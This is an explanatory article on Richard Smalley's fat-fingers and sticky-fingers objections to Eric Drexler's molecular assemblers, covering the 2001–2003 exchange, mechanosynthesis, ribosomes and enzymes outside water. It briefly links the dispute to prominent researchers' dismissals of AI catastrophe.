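# Richard Smalley's Fat-Fingers Objection and Prominent Researchers' Dismissals of AI Catastrophe

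## What was the dispute about?

Between 2001 and 2003, K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in print over whether a machine could build objects by bringing molecules together one at a time, each in a chosen place. Drexler, an American engineer, had proposed such machines and named them molecular assemblers. Smalley, an American chemist with a Nobel Prize, answered that nobody would ever build one. The fat-fingers objection is the first half of his best-known argument, that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky for the job.

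Richard Smalley and Eric Drexler both believed in nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few billionths of a metre across. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced them as two of the field's biggest advocates. They disagreed about what the field could eventually make and about whether public warnings of disaster would help or harm it. Without the second disagreement, the first would probably have stayed among specialists.

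### Drexler's proposal

Drexler, born in 1955, trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked in the 1970s on space colonies and solar sails. In 1979 he came across a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman had given twenty years earlier, about factories that build smaller factories, down to machines that work with atoms. Drexler published his first paper on the idea in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He suggested that chemists could design new proteins as a first step towards machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology for the Technical Reader* lists this as the first journal article on the subject. The institute is not a neutral source, since Drexler co-founded it in 1986 with Christine Peterson to prepare the public for such technologies.

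*Engines of Creation*, Drexler's book for general readers, came out in the same year. It described assemblers that could make almost anything precisely and without pollution, repair bodies well enough to make people nearly immortal, and open the solar system to settlement. Drexler made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis and, by a Slashdot reviewer's count, has 556 pages and 450 equations. Many people who argued about assemblers had read only the first book or neither.

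In a 2003 open letter, Drexler defined assemblers as devices "able to guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision". Chemists were still using this definition in 2020, when the paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* repeated it almost word for word.

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist usually mixes substances in a liquid, and heat moves the molecules about until some of them collide in a way that makes them bond. The chemist picks the ingredients and the conditions but does not steer individual molecules. An assembler would steer them, using a device that carries a reactive molecule on its tip to one spot on the object under construction. The molecule bonds there, and the tip withdraws to fetch the next one. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis, which means chemistry in which a mechanical device, rather than random motion, brings the molecules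 together. It relies on positional control, which means deciding what reacts with what by fixing where the molecules are.

In one of Drexler's examples, which Baum's magazine illustrated, a tool adds carbon to a growing structure. It pushes a small carbon-bearing molecule into a strained bond on the surface. It then twists a quarter turn, which breaks half of the double bond between the carbon and the tool, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon behind.

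Popular accounts often described something cruder, a robot that picks up single atoms and sets them down like bricks. MIT Technology Review's *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (1999), for instance, described the assembler as "mechanically positioning atoms into virtually any configuration". Drexler's own phrasing sometimes added to the confusion. In *Toward closure* (2003), he still wrote of "atom-by-atom control", and had to explain that this meant controlling where each atom ends up in the product, without gripping every atom separately along the way. Much of the later argument depends on that difference.

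### Why the machines had to copy themselves

A single assembler that adds a few atoms at a time would be too slow to make much material. Smalley assumed in 2001 that it could place a billion atoms a second. At that rate, it would need about 19 million years to place the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in twelve grams of carbon.

The calculation changes if an assembler can copy itself. Suppose it consists of a billion atoms and still places a billion atoms a second, so it can build a copy in one second. The number of assemblers then doubles every second, reaching about 10¹⁸ after a minute. Together they could place the twelve grams in under a millisecond. Drexler and his colleagues objected that their own designs ran a thousand times slower, at about a million steps a second. At that speed, the minute of doubling would take roughly 17 hours, but copying would still determine whether assemblers could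 be used for industrial production.

As early as 1997, in an interview that Pescovitz published as *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Smalley pointed out that the promise of endless abundance depended on assemblers being about a thousandth of a millimetre across, so that a coffee cup could hold billions. If each one were the size of a sugar cube and still handled one atom at a time, a cupful would take years to make anything.

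By the time of *Nanosystems*, Drexler was proposing a factory instead. As Freitas and Merkle summarise the design in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), small organic molecules enter in solution, and a first set of mechanisms sorts and orients them. Ten stages of progressively larger machines then join small parts into bigger ones, producing an object of about a kilogram in about an hour. Drexler used "molecular manufacturing" for the general approach of making large products through sequences of reactions directed by non-biological molecular machines. He later applied the name to his whole programme, because "nanotechnology" had come to include work on fine powders and small electronics. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory, so the plan still allowed for copying, but it had no free-roaming machines. Even in December 2003, Smalley was mostly addressing the free-standing,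 self-copying "nanobot" he had read about in the 1986 book.

### Smalley

Smalley was born in Akron, Ohio, in 1943. *Richard Errett Smalley* (Hafner, 2006) records that he credited his interest in science partly to the launch of Sputnik and worked at Shell for four years before earning a doctorate at Princeton in 1973. He joined Rice University in Houston in 1976, where he built an apparatus that vaporised almost any material with a laser, so that he could study the small clusters its atoms formed as they cooled.

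In September 1985 Harold Kroto, a British chemist interested in the carbon around stars, came to Houston to try the machine on carbon. Over eleven days Kroto, Smalley, their colleague Robert Curl and two graduate students kept finding clusters of exactly 60 atoms. They proposed that the atoms formed a closed cage with the pattern of a football, and named it buckminsterfullerene, after the architect of geodesic domes. Carbon cages of this kind are called fullerenes, or "buckyballs". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1996), no physicist or chemist had expected carbon in so symmetrical a form, and the paper met criticism as well as enthusiasm. Smalley therefore knew what it was like to have colleagues doubt a structure he had published. Two physicists confirmed the structure in 1990 by producing the substance in quantity, and Curl, Kroto and Smalley shared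 the chemistry prize in 1996.

He then turned to carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms that conduct electricity. Rice University's *Nanotech pioneer, Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dead at 62* (2005) credits him with the first method for producing single-walled nanotubes continuously. He also became a public advocate for nanotechnology, and in 1999 he testified to the House of Representatives for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. Rice University's *Rice remembers Nobel laureate Richard Smalley* (2005) quotes him promising that people would soon build things "atom by atom, with the ultimate level of finesse", a statement that, taken alone, could pass for one of Drexler's.

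The likeness reflects Drexler's influence on Smalley, who read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that the book had started his own journey in nanotechnology. But Smalley rejected the assembler, which other scientists also doubted. MIT Technology Review reported in 1999 that few chemists, physicists or materials scientists saw any evidence that assemblers would be possible. The IBM physicist Donald Eigler, whose group moved single atoms, called Drexler's ideas "nanofanciful notions".

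### Grey goo

A machine that can copy itself from materials around it could keep doing so until something stopped it. Drexler raised this danger himself in "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes in its account of the risk, he imagined artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones, that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario in which self-copying machines consume the living world and leave only more of themselves became known as grey goo.

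For over a decade, mainly enthusiasts and science-fiction writers worried about this. Then in April 2000 *Wired* ran "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies. Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, and President Clinton had made him co-chairman of an advisory committee on information technology. Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, credits the essay with starting a worldwide discussion. Two years later the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. According to *University of Toronto Magazine*, many people think it is unfair to link grey goo with nanotechnology as a whole.

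Smalley feared that stories about dangerous self-copying nanobots would cost the field its public support. In comments supporting the federal programme, he called such nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* quoted the remark. Drexler had drawn a different lesson from the same danger, that the United States and its allies should do the research first. In June 2004, after the dispute had ended, he and Chris Phoenix published a paper on how to manufacture at scale without runaway machines. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as an answer to an "overactive fear".

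### The order of events

Smalley was talking about fat and sticky fingers before the article that made them famous. In November 1997 he gave the keynote talk at the Foresight Institute's conference in Palo Alto, and afterwards Pescovitz asked him what stood in the way of universal assemblers. "The two problems I often talk about are fat fingers and sticky fingers," Smalley replied. He was less absolute then than he later became, telling Pescovitz that with a catalyst or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up reactions in cells) at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it". Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and ally of Drexler, debated the objection with him at the same conference. In a mailing-list post a few weeks later, Bishop (1997) reported hearing that they continued over dinner.

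The public dispute then ran as follows:

- September 2001: Smalley published his case in *Scientific American*, as *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Beneath the title stood the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, and the answer: "never".
- October 2001: Drexler and seven co-authors, Merkle among them, replied on the website of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. The reply was online by the 24th, when Butler (2001) praised its good manners on a mailing list.
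- 16 April 2003: Drexler sent Smalley an open letter, with copies to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists, accusing him of misrepresenting the proposal.
- 2 July 2003: Drexler wrote again, because the answer that Smalley had promised within a few weeks had not come.
- 1 December 2003: *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter together with Smalley's reply, Drexler's answer and a closing letter from Smalley.
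- 28 October 2005: Smalley died of leukemia in Houston, at 62.

### Eminent-scientist dismissal

Smalley's "never" is an example of an eminent-scientist dismissal, a public rejection of a claim by a scientist whose standing gives the rejection weight. The term does not imply that the scientist is right or wrong. Leading physicists, for example, correctly dismiss perpetual-motion machines this way. Nor does it imply that the scientist gave no reasons. Smalley gave several, and readers can check them independently of his Nobel Prize.

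Some of the most honoured researchers in machine learning have flatly rejected the argument that AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control (AI catastrophe, for short). Some people who make this argument cite the precedent of Smalley, a Nobel laureate who they think refuted a machine that nobody had proposed. Worries about nanotechnology and AI also share some of their origins, since Drexler's 1986 chapter on destruction warned of "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together.

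## Does the fingers objection work?

Smalley thought no machine could control how a few atoms break their old bonds and form new ones in a space roughly a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. He argued that the parts controlling the atoms would be too big to fit and too sticky to release what they carried. He made this case in a few paragraphs for general readers, so it is short enough to check one claim at a time.

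### The argument in steps

The reasoning in Smalley's 2001 article runs roughly like this:

1. In an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site move together, and each bond depends on the position and identity of all the atoms nearby.
2. A machine that inserts a new atom must therefore control the existing atoms in the region as well as the new one.
3. To do that, it needs a separate manipulator arm for each atom.
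4. The fingers of those arms consist of atoms too, so they cannot shrink below a certain size, and a region one nanometre on a side has no room for them all.
5. The fingers will also stick to the atom they are moving, so it will "often be impossible" to release it in precisely the right spot.
6. Both problems are fundamental, and no design can avoid them.
7. Self-replicating mechanical nanobots are therefore impossible.

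Steps 1 to 4 are the fat-fingers objection, and step 5 is the sticky-fingers objection.

Step 4 is true. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that a steady enough arm could be about 100 nanometres tall and 30 wide. Even if fifteen such arms tapered to points, they could not all reach into one cubic nanometre, which holds only about 176 atoms even in diamond.

Step 3 is much weaker, and Smalley does not argue for it. He presents it as an imagined defender's answer ("No problem, you say"), which is to add an arm for every atom, and then shows that the arms won't fit. This rules out the defender's machine, but it would rule out every other machine only if separate arms were the only way to control the neighbouring atoms. In a solid or a large molecule, existing bonds hold most atoms more or less in place.

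The sticky-fingers half of the objection has a different gap. If an atom "often" stays stuck to the tool, then it sometimes comes off, and an engineer would look for the combinations of tool, atom and surface in which it does. In the next sentence Smalley calls the problem "fundamental", and he then concludes that a nanobot "will never become more than a futurist's daydream", without giving any further premise.

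The gap would close with the extra premise that an assembler must be able to carry out every reaction, including those in which the atom sticks. Smalley had used something like this premise a few years earlier. In a passage from his web page at Rice, which Eugene Leitl copied into a mailing-list discussion in December 1997, Smalley wrote that a robot assembler would need to control every atom within a few bond lengths of the reaction site to be "completely universal". He also granted that, on scales above a nanometre, Drexler's picture of a mechanical robot "almost certainly will work".

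The argument is much stronger against a universal assembler, because a single structure the machine can't build would refute the claim that it can build anything. Drexler partly invited this attack by promising machines that could make almost anything. But Smalley's 2001 conclusion covers every self-replicating mechanical nanobot, and a machine that copies itself needs only the reactions that produce its own parts to work.

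In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, the philosopher Otávio Bueno reads Smalley more generously, treating the fingers as a reductio that takes Drexler's talk of "mechanically positioning" molecules literally to show where it leads. On this reading, Smalley was challenging Drexler to stop describing machinery and explain the chemistry. That was a fair request, but it is hard to see how it could justify "never", because a proposal with missing details may still turn out to be right.

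### The replication arithmetic

Before raising the fingers objection in his article, Smalley calculated how much self-copying machines could produce. He concluded that a large number of nanobots could make 50 kilograms of product a second. He used a mole of material as his reference amount, which is about 6 × 10²³ atoms and which he took to weigh 30 grams.

With one atom per step and Smalley's other assumptions left alone, the slower rate in *Nanosystems* changes his figures as follows:

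| | A billion atoms a second | A million atoms a second |
|---|---|---|
| One machine makes a mole | 19 million years | 19 billion years |
| One machine copies itself | 1 second | 1,000 seconds |
| Sixty doublings | 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 10¹⁸ machines make a mole | 0.6 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds |

In their October 2001 reply, Drexler and his seven co-authors stressed this discrepancy of three orders of magnitude, which they wrote "suggests at best an inadequate grasp of the proposal". They added that diamond-like machines running at Smalley's speed would overheat and decompose within milliseconds, so nobody could reach his figures just by running the machines faster.

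They were right about the number, but correcting it changes less than one might expect. The army of machines now takes most of a day to appear, instead of a minute, which gives people some time to notice it. But ten more doublings, which take under three hours, multiply the number of machines by about a thousand and bring total output back to Smalley's 50 kilograms a second. A copying time of 1,000 seconds is also close to what the fastest-growing common bacteria achieve, since they divide about every 20 minutes. Both columns assume unlimited raw material and energy, and that assumption is probably the more serious flaw in any story of runaway growth.

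The correction also strengthens one of Smalley's points. At the slower rate, a lone assembler would need longer than the age of the universe to make 30 grams of material, so the proposal depends even more on copying, or on some other way of getting enormous numbers of machines. The rate doesn't affect the fingers objection, because a tool that cannot release an atom in the right place will fail at any speed.

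### Adding one carbon atom

Mechanosynthesis, as its proponents describe it, does not involve a crowd of fingers around an atom. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, compares the assembler to an industrial robot, which controls the direction a part faces as well as its position. The carbon-deposition reaction pictured in the 2003 magazine feature is a good test of Smalley's premises because it is specific enough to follow bond by bond. Merkle describes it in the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, an advocacy piece that nonetheless cites calculations he published with Stephen Walch in 1998.

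1. **The surface.** The workpiece is a face of a diamond crystal on which neighbouring carbon atoms have joined in pairs, called dimers. A strained double bond links the two atoms of each pair, so the pair reacts easily.
2. **The tool.** The tip carries a group called a vinylidenecarbene. At its end is a carbon atom with a double bond to the rest of the tool and two electrons that take part in no bond, which makes it extremely reactive.
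3. **The approach.** The arm moves the tip to a chosen dimer, and the end carbon inserts itself there. Merkle calls the path "barrier-free", meaning that the atoms do not have to climb an energy hill before they react.
4. **The twist.** A double bond has two components. The sigma bond lies along the line between the atoms, and the pi bond comes from electron clouds on either side of that line, which overlap only while they are parallel. Turning the tool by 90 degrees sets the clouds at right angles and breaks the pi bond.
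5. **The pull.** Only the sigma bond now connects the carbon to the tool. The arm pulls back, the bond breaks, and the carbon stays on the dimer.

The arm then has to get a fresh carbon before it can repeat the operation.

This sequence uses one manipulator. The diamond crystal holds the surrounding atoms on one side and the rigid tool holds those on the other, so the reaction can involve as many atoms as Smalley supposed without needing an arm for each.

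The tool has to be sticky to carry the carbon, but the surface is sticky too. The transfer works if the surface holds the atom more strongly than the tool does at the moment of separation, and the twist is meant to weaken the tool's grip. In effect, Smalley considered the atom's attraction to the finger but not its attraction to the destination.

Drexler and the chemist Damian Allis later quantified this for another tool, a stiff hydrocarbon that carries two carbon atoms at a time under strain. In *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005), they calculated that moving the pair to any of a set of target structures releases, on average, more than 38 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, that is compatible with about one failed transfer in 10²⁴ attempts. This figure covers only failures in which the carbon does not transfer. A dirty surface,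 a damaged tool or a tip in the wrong place could spoil the product far more often.

Other calculations gave similar results. In a conference abstract hosted by the Foresight Institute, Walch described a carbene tool adding a third carbon to a two-carbon bridge on a different diamond face, through steps that release energy overall. In 2006, a group that included Freitas and Merkle used over 100,000 hours of processor time to model a germanium-based tool above a 200-atom diamond surface. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the modeled tool placed its pair of carbons at both room temperature and 80 kelvin (about −193 °C).

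Most of these researchers wanted assemblers to work, and their simulations begin with a finished tool already in place above a clean surface. That leaves out much of the practical difficulty, which experimenters have since had to face, most recently Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The calculations are still some evidence against Smalley's claim of impossibility, because he said the difficulty was fundamental, and standard quantum chemistry did not reveal it in the particular reactions studied.

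### Heat and position

Positional control also requires the tip to be in its intended position, but at room temperature every part of the machine vibrates. According to the reference work AccessScience, this thermal vibration matters far more than quantum uncertainty for nanomechanical parts at room temperature.

The size of the error depends on how stiffly the arm holds the tip. If the arm behaves like a spring, the typical displacement σ along one direction is

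σ = √(kT / kₛ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and kₛ is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Freitas uses this approximation, and *Biotechnology as a route to nanotechnology* (2010) applies it to a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which scanning probe microscopes can reach. At 300 kelvin, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing by 10 and taking the square root gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the typical error is around an eighth of a bond length.

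Some errors will be much larger than the typical one, though. The displacements follow a bell curve, and a tip with this stiffness would be off by more than half a bond length in about one of every 6,000 observations. If every error that large caused a mistake, that rate would be alarming in a machine that has to complete a billion steps to copy itself. But the typical error shrinks with the square root of the stiffness, and the chance of a large error shrinks much faster. An arm four times as stiff has half the typical error, and it is off by more than half a bond length less than once in ten trillion observations. Cooling the machine also reduces the error. Designers can therefore trade size, stiffness and temperature against reliability, at least on paper.

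Leitl pointed out in 1997, after skimming the web page, that none of this was Smalley's complaint. He took the objection to be about control, with too many atoms moving at once and "coarse handles attached only to a few of them". He guessed that an accuracy of 0.01 nanometres would be plenty and 0.1 too little, and the calculated figure is close to the first value. He was more worried that contaminants might settle on the surface, that neighbouring atoms might block the tool, and that nobody knew how to build the first assembler without already having one. He thought that enough severe difficulties of this kind could defeat the project even if no law of physics ruled it out. This objection is arguably better than Smalley's, though less quotable.

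### The 2001 rebuttal

Drexler and his co-authors called their reply "A Debate About Assemblers". According to the Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*, it appeared with an answer to George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had also written for the special issue.

Their reply to the fat-fingers objection was that many reactions have only two reactants. A surface can hold one and a single tip can hold the other, so one finger is enough. They pointed to experiments with the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves an extremely sharp needle over a surface and can also push or carry single molecules. Freitas and Merkle, two of the co-authors, repeated the argument in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and cited Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee, who had used such a microscope's tip to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two.

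On its own, this reply partly misses Smalley's point, because it concerns the number of reactants and he was counting atoms. Two reactants can easily contain fifteen atoms that shift during the reaction, and bringing the reactants together does not obviously determine where all fifteen end up. The reply leaves out that the bonds inside each reactant hold its atoms together, so the arm needs to steer only each reactant as a whole. Drexler made this explicit in his 2003 letter in Baum's magazine, explaining that because atoms are "sticky", they stay bonded to their neighbours and need no fingers of their own.

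The co-authors also distinguished the precision of the product from the precision of the process. A chemist can make a molecule with every atom in the right place without guiding each one there. If working with very small pieces proved too awkward, Freitas and Merkle added, chemists could use ordinary methods to make parts of 10 to 100 atoms, and a machine could then join them. Parts of that size are close to the scale at which Smalley had accepted the robot metaphor in 1997. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, since two large parts still meet at a small reaction site, but there are fewer such sites and more room for the tools.

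They agreed that some reactions have the sticky fingers problem, but replied that it doesn't follow that all of them do. Since Smalley had written "often", this seems decisive against the argument as he stated it. Freitas and Merkle also searched for a published design that relied on sticky fingers. They found only an informal proposal for a machine made of plastic blocks almost half a centimetre wide, which would dip the blocks in glue.

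### A sceptic's case against Smalley

The physicist Richard Jones doubted that Drexler's programme would succeed, but he also thought that a central part of Smalley's argument was wrong. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, Jones addressed the abstract version of step 1, which Smalley had used in 1997 and returned to in 2003. Each atom near the site can move in three dimensions, so a handful of atoms has perhaps 10 to 30 dimensions in which to go astray. Smalley doubted that one arm, moving in a few directions, could guide them all along the right path.

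Jones answered by asking what guides the atoms in a flask. Chemists mix and heat ingredients and often get mainly the product they wanted, although no one positions the individual atoms. Physicists explain this by treating energy as height in a landscape. The ingredients sit in one deep valley and the product in another, with a mountain pass between them. A few side valleys lead to unwanted products. The atoms almost never cross the peaks, because that would take far too much energy, so the shape of the landscape guides them through the pass.

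Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other in place leaves the atoms fewer ways to move, which Jones argued should simplify the route. If the number of dimensions alone made control impossible, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too.

Jones also cited an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to turn two molecules of iodobenzene into one of biphenyl. They prepared the pieces, brought them together and then bonded them. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled out exactly this sort of reaction, but he added two caveats. The experimenters worked at 20 kelvin (about −253 °C), presumably to stop the molecules from moving about. They also had to pass electrons in and out of the tip, because pushing the pieces together was not enough to make them react.

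Given those caveats, a more modest version of Smalley's view could still be right. Jones's landscape argument shows that chemists can expect many reactions to proceed unguided, but not that these include all the reactions a whole factory would need, or that those would all work with dry tools at useful speeds. Smalley moved towards this question of selectivity in 2003, when he argued that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

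### What the ribosome proves

The best-known argument in the rebuttal concerns the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in every living cell. Drexler and his co-authors called it a biological molecular assembler that "suffers from neither the 'fat finger' nor the 'sticky finger' problem". They asked why these problems, if both are fundamental, would stop mechanical assemblers but not the ribosome.

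A bacterial ribosome is about 20 nanometres across. It reads a strand of messenger RNA, on which each group of three chemical letters specifies one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Smaller molecules called transfer RNAs carry the amino acids. In the account that Freitas and Merkle give in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, one cycle goes like this:

1. A transfer RNA carrying the next amino acid enters the first of three sites, where its own letters have to match those on the messenger strand.
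2. The unfinished protein chain, which hangs from another transfer RNA at the second site, bonds to the new amino acid and comes off its old carrier in the same reaction.
3. The ribosome moves along the strand by one group of letters, about 1.3 nanometres. The carrier that now holds the chain takes the second site, and the empty one leaves through the third.

At body temperature, a bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 40 amino acids a second this way.

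The ribosome avoids both of Smalley's problems. It is enormous compared with the bond it forms, but it holds the parts in shaped pockets, so it doesn't need a separate arm for each atom. The carrier loses its hold on the chain as the new bond forms, which solves the release problem. Smalley's steps 4 and 5 start from the facts that manipulators consist of atoms and that atoms stick, which are both true of a ribosome. If those facts alone ruled out precise construction, ribosomes could not build proteins, so Smalley is wrong to call the problems "fundamental".

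The co-authors wanted to go further, though. They asked why anyone should expect that no other class of structures can be made with positional techniques if proteins can. The question is reasonable, but it does not show that a dry, general-purpose assembler would work, and the ribosome differs from such an assembler in several important ways.

Transfer RNAs carrying amino acids drift through the watery interior of the cell until a matching one happens to reach the ribosome. Drexler's machines are supposed to replace this random motion. So the ribosome is evidence that a molecular machine can control where a bond forms, but much weaker evidence that one can deliver reactive parts by conveyor. The ribosome also makes only one kind of bond, between 20 kinds of part, and produces a flexible chain that folds up largely by itself, whereas a block of diamond is a rigid network in which each interior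 atom has four neighbours.

The ribosome is also too inaccurate for Drexler's purposes. Freitas and Merkle put its error rate at about 0.05 per cent for each amino acid. The proteins in a bacterial ribosome contain about 6,025 amino acids, so a newly made ribosome should have about three wrong ones on average, which cells evidently tolerate. A machine that made a billion placements with the same error rate would get about 500,000 wrong. Drexler's designs might be much more accurate, but showing that would require calculations and experiments on the designs themselves.

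Even as an example of copying, the ribosome is incomplete, because it cannot make RNA, which accounts for about two-thirds of a bacterial ribosome's mass. Other enzymes have to make the RNA, and the finished pieces then assemble themselves in solution. Freitas and Merkle therefore describe the ribosome as the key component of a self-replicating system, not as a complete replicator.

They also argued that the two sides had unequal burdens of proof. One workable design would prove assemblers possible, whereas Smalley would have had to rule out every design, including those nobody had thought of yet. This is correct, and it counts heavily against the claim that assemblers can never be built. But in 2004 the supporters had no working assembler, and Freitas and Merkle compared its absence with the lack of moon rockets in 1950. Smalley had already accepted, in the December 2003 exchange, that a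 tool like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, and was asking how anyone would make one work without water.

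## What happened in the 2003 exchange?

Smalley's argument improved during 2003. He started the year with the fingers objection, but by December he was arguing that when a machine pushes two molecules together, they will usually react in the wrong way. This objection is harder for Drexler to answer. Smalley put it most clearly in the last of the four letters, and the magazine gave Drexler no chance to reply.

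### Drexler's two open letters

Drexler wrote in April to correct what he called Smalley's "public misrepresentation" of his work. His main charge was that Smalley had attacked a straw man. He wrote that no published design used a set of fingers to manipulate single atoms, and he named these imaginary parts "Smalley fingers". He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, and he listed ten of his own publications, from 1981 to 1999, as evidence.

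The charge is mostly fair, though Drexler's imagery had encouraged the mistake. Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, quotes Drexler wondering in 1995 how chemists had achieved so much without "molecular hands", a phrase that could understandably lead a reader to expect fingers. But Smalley's 2001 argument requires many arms that each grip an atom, which is very different from a hand that holds one part.

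Drexler wrote in the letter that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither have nor need Smalley fingers. That sentence later caused trouble. He meant that artificial machines could work without fingers, as the cell's machines do. He did not say that assemblers would contain enzymes.

He also asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, which Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute had raised in testimony to a House committee a week earlier. He ended by quoting Smalley's 2000 remark that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong". Smalley never responded to either point in the magazine.

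Smalley had not answered by July, so Drexler wrote again and compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time". In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". In March 2003 he told the president's science advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time, "with molecular perfection". Drexler asked whether Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position, and suggested that Smalley's silence implied that he had.

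The quotations are awkward for Smalley, but they don't quite contradict each other. Chemists routinely make molecules with every atom in the right place, so a chemist can expect atomically perfect products and still doubt that a robot arm is the way to make them. The silence is even weaker evidence, since people leave letters unanswered for many reasons.

### Smalley's reply

Smalley's answer, as Baum's magazine printed it, opens warmly. He apologised "if I have offended or misrepresented you", said he had not meant to, and thanked Drexler for *Engines of Creation*. The apology is conditional, and he never said whether he now thought the 2001 article had described Drexler's proposal correctly.

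Smalley then wrote that he was glad Drexler seemed to agree that Smalley fingers were impossible. Drexler had agreed, but only because he thought them irrelevant, and Smalley conceded more than Drexler did. In 2001 Smalley had ruled out every self-replicating mechanical nanobot, but now he claimed agreement only that this one design, out of infinitely many conceivable ones, would never work.

Smalley tried to recover part of his argument by extending the objection to whole molecules. He argued that controlling an incoming molecule would take even more fingers than controlling a single atom, because a molecule has several atoms. Bueno thinks Smalley considered this version stronger than the original, since the difficulty grows with every atom. It is probably weaker, because the bonds in a molecule such as benzene already hold its atoms in a ring without any fingers.

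The more interesting part of the letter starts when Smalley asks what an assembler would use instead of fingers. He answered on Drexler's behalf that it would use something "like enzymes and ribosomes", and he accepted that such a tool could do precise chemistry. But he had taken those words from Drexler's sentence about what assemblers lack, and so he mistook a comparison for a design. Bueno reads the sentence the same way. He gave the name "Smalley's dilemma" to the argument that Smalley built on it:

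- If the assembler works in water, it can build only things that are stable in water. Smalley doubted that it could ever make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and without those he saw no way to a radio or a laser.
- If it works without water, it needs an enzyme-like chemistry that, in his words, "has eluded us for centuries".

Smalley also asked where the enzymes would come from, and how the nanobot would pick the right one, detect when that enzyme was damaged, and correct its own errors.

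Smalley's list of materials is a bit odd because it includes copper, which is quite stable in water. People make water pipes from it, and factories routinely plate it onto other metals from watery solutions. Living things do not make copper wire, but it would have given them little evolutionary advantage. The list therefore shows what organisms have made so far, but is only weak evidence of what designed tools could make in water. Smalley had a stronger case with a material like silicon, which engineers purify and crystallise at temperatures no enzyme survives.

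Smalley had once been more hopeful about dry chemistry. *Why did Smalley change his mind?*, a post by MartinBaldan on the Foresight Institute's site, collects passages from a talk that Smalley seems to have given in December 1996. In the talk, he imagined building "on the dry side, without water and living cells", with the precision that life achieves in water. He said the world needed this urgently and he was confident of success. In 2003, Smalley did not mention any result from the intervening years that had changed his mind.

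### Do enzymes need water?

Smalley wrote that enzymes and ribosomes "can only work in water". Chemists had known for nearly twenty years that this was wrong for enzymes.

In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov reported in *Science* that a fat-splitting enzyme from the pig pancreas, a lipase, worked in a liquid that was almost entirely organic. When they dried the enzyme further, it withstood 100 °C for hours and was still highly active at that temperature. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, cited this paper against Smalley on the day the letters appeared. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, sided firmly with Drexler, but the paper supports his point.

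Removing water can even let an enzyme catalyze additional reactions. In water, a lipase splits fats and other compounds called esters by adding water across a bond. When hardly any water is present, little of that reaction can occur, and the same enzyme can instead join an acid and an alcohol to make an ester. By 2001 chemists had found many such reactions that are impossible in water, some enzymes that worked on gases, and several commercial uses.

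Adlercreutz (2008) reports in *Fundamentals of Biocatalysis in Neat Organic Solvents* that some enzymes are several orders of magnitude less active in these solvents than in water, although chemists can often restore activity to the same order of magnitude as in water by choosing the preparation and conditions carefully. Enzymes in these solvents also tend to keep a few tightly bound water molecules, so they are usually not completely dry. Zhou, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) later removed the solvent altogether. In *Superanionic Solvent‐Free Liquid Enzymes Exhibit Enhanced Structures and Activities*, they worked with liquids made of proteins and a polymer surfactant, and reported that both structure and activity improved.

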